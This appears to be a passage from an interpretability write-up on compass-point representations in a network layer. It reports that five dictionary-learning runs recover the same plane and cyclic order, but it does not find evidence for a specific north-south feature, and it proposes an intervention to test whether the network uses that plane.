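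The first principal components point at 12, 71, 38, 155 and 104 degrees in a common frame. Four of the ten pairs pass the 0.7 threshold, about as many as would with random axes. In each run, the two components account for 51% and 49% of the variance, so the data don't clearly favour either axis.

The results justify the claim that five independently initialised dictionaries recover nearly the same plane for compass points in this layer and place the points around it in the same cyclic order.

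These results do not support the claim that the network has a north–south feature that it uses to work out directions. Every run's plane contains the north–south line, but it also contains every other line through the centre, and comparing the runs gives no reason to pick that one. Nobody has altered the plane either, so whether the network uses it is untested. Replacing the position for north with the one for east, in prompts that ask what lies to the right, would test this without choosing an axis.
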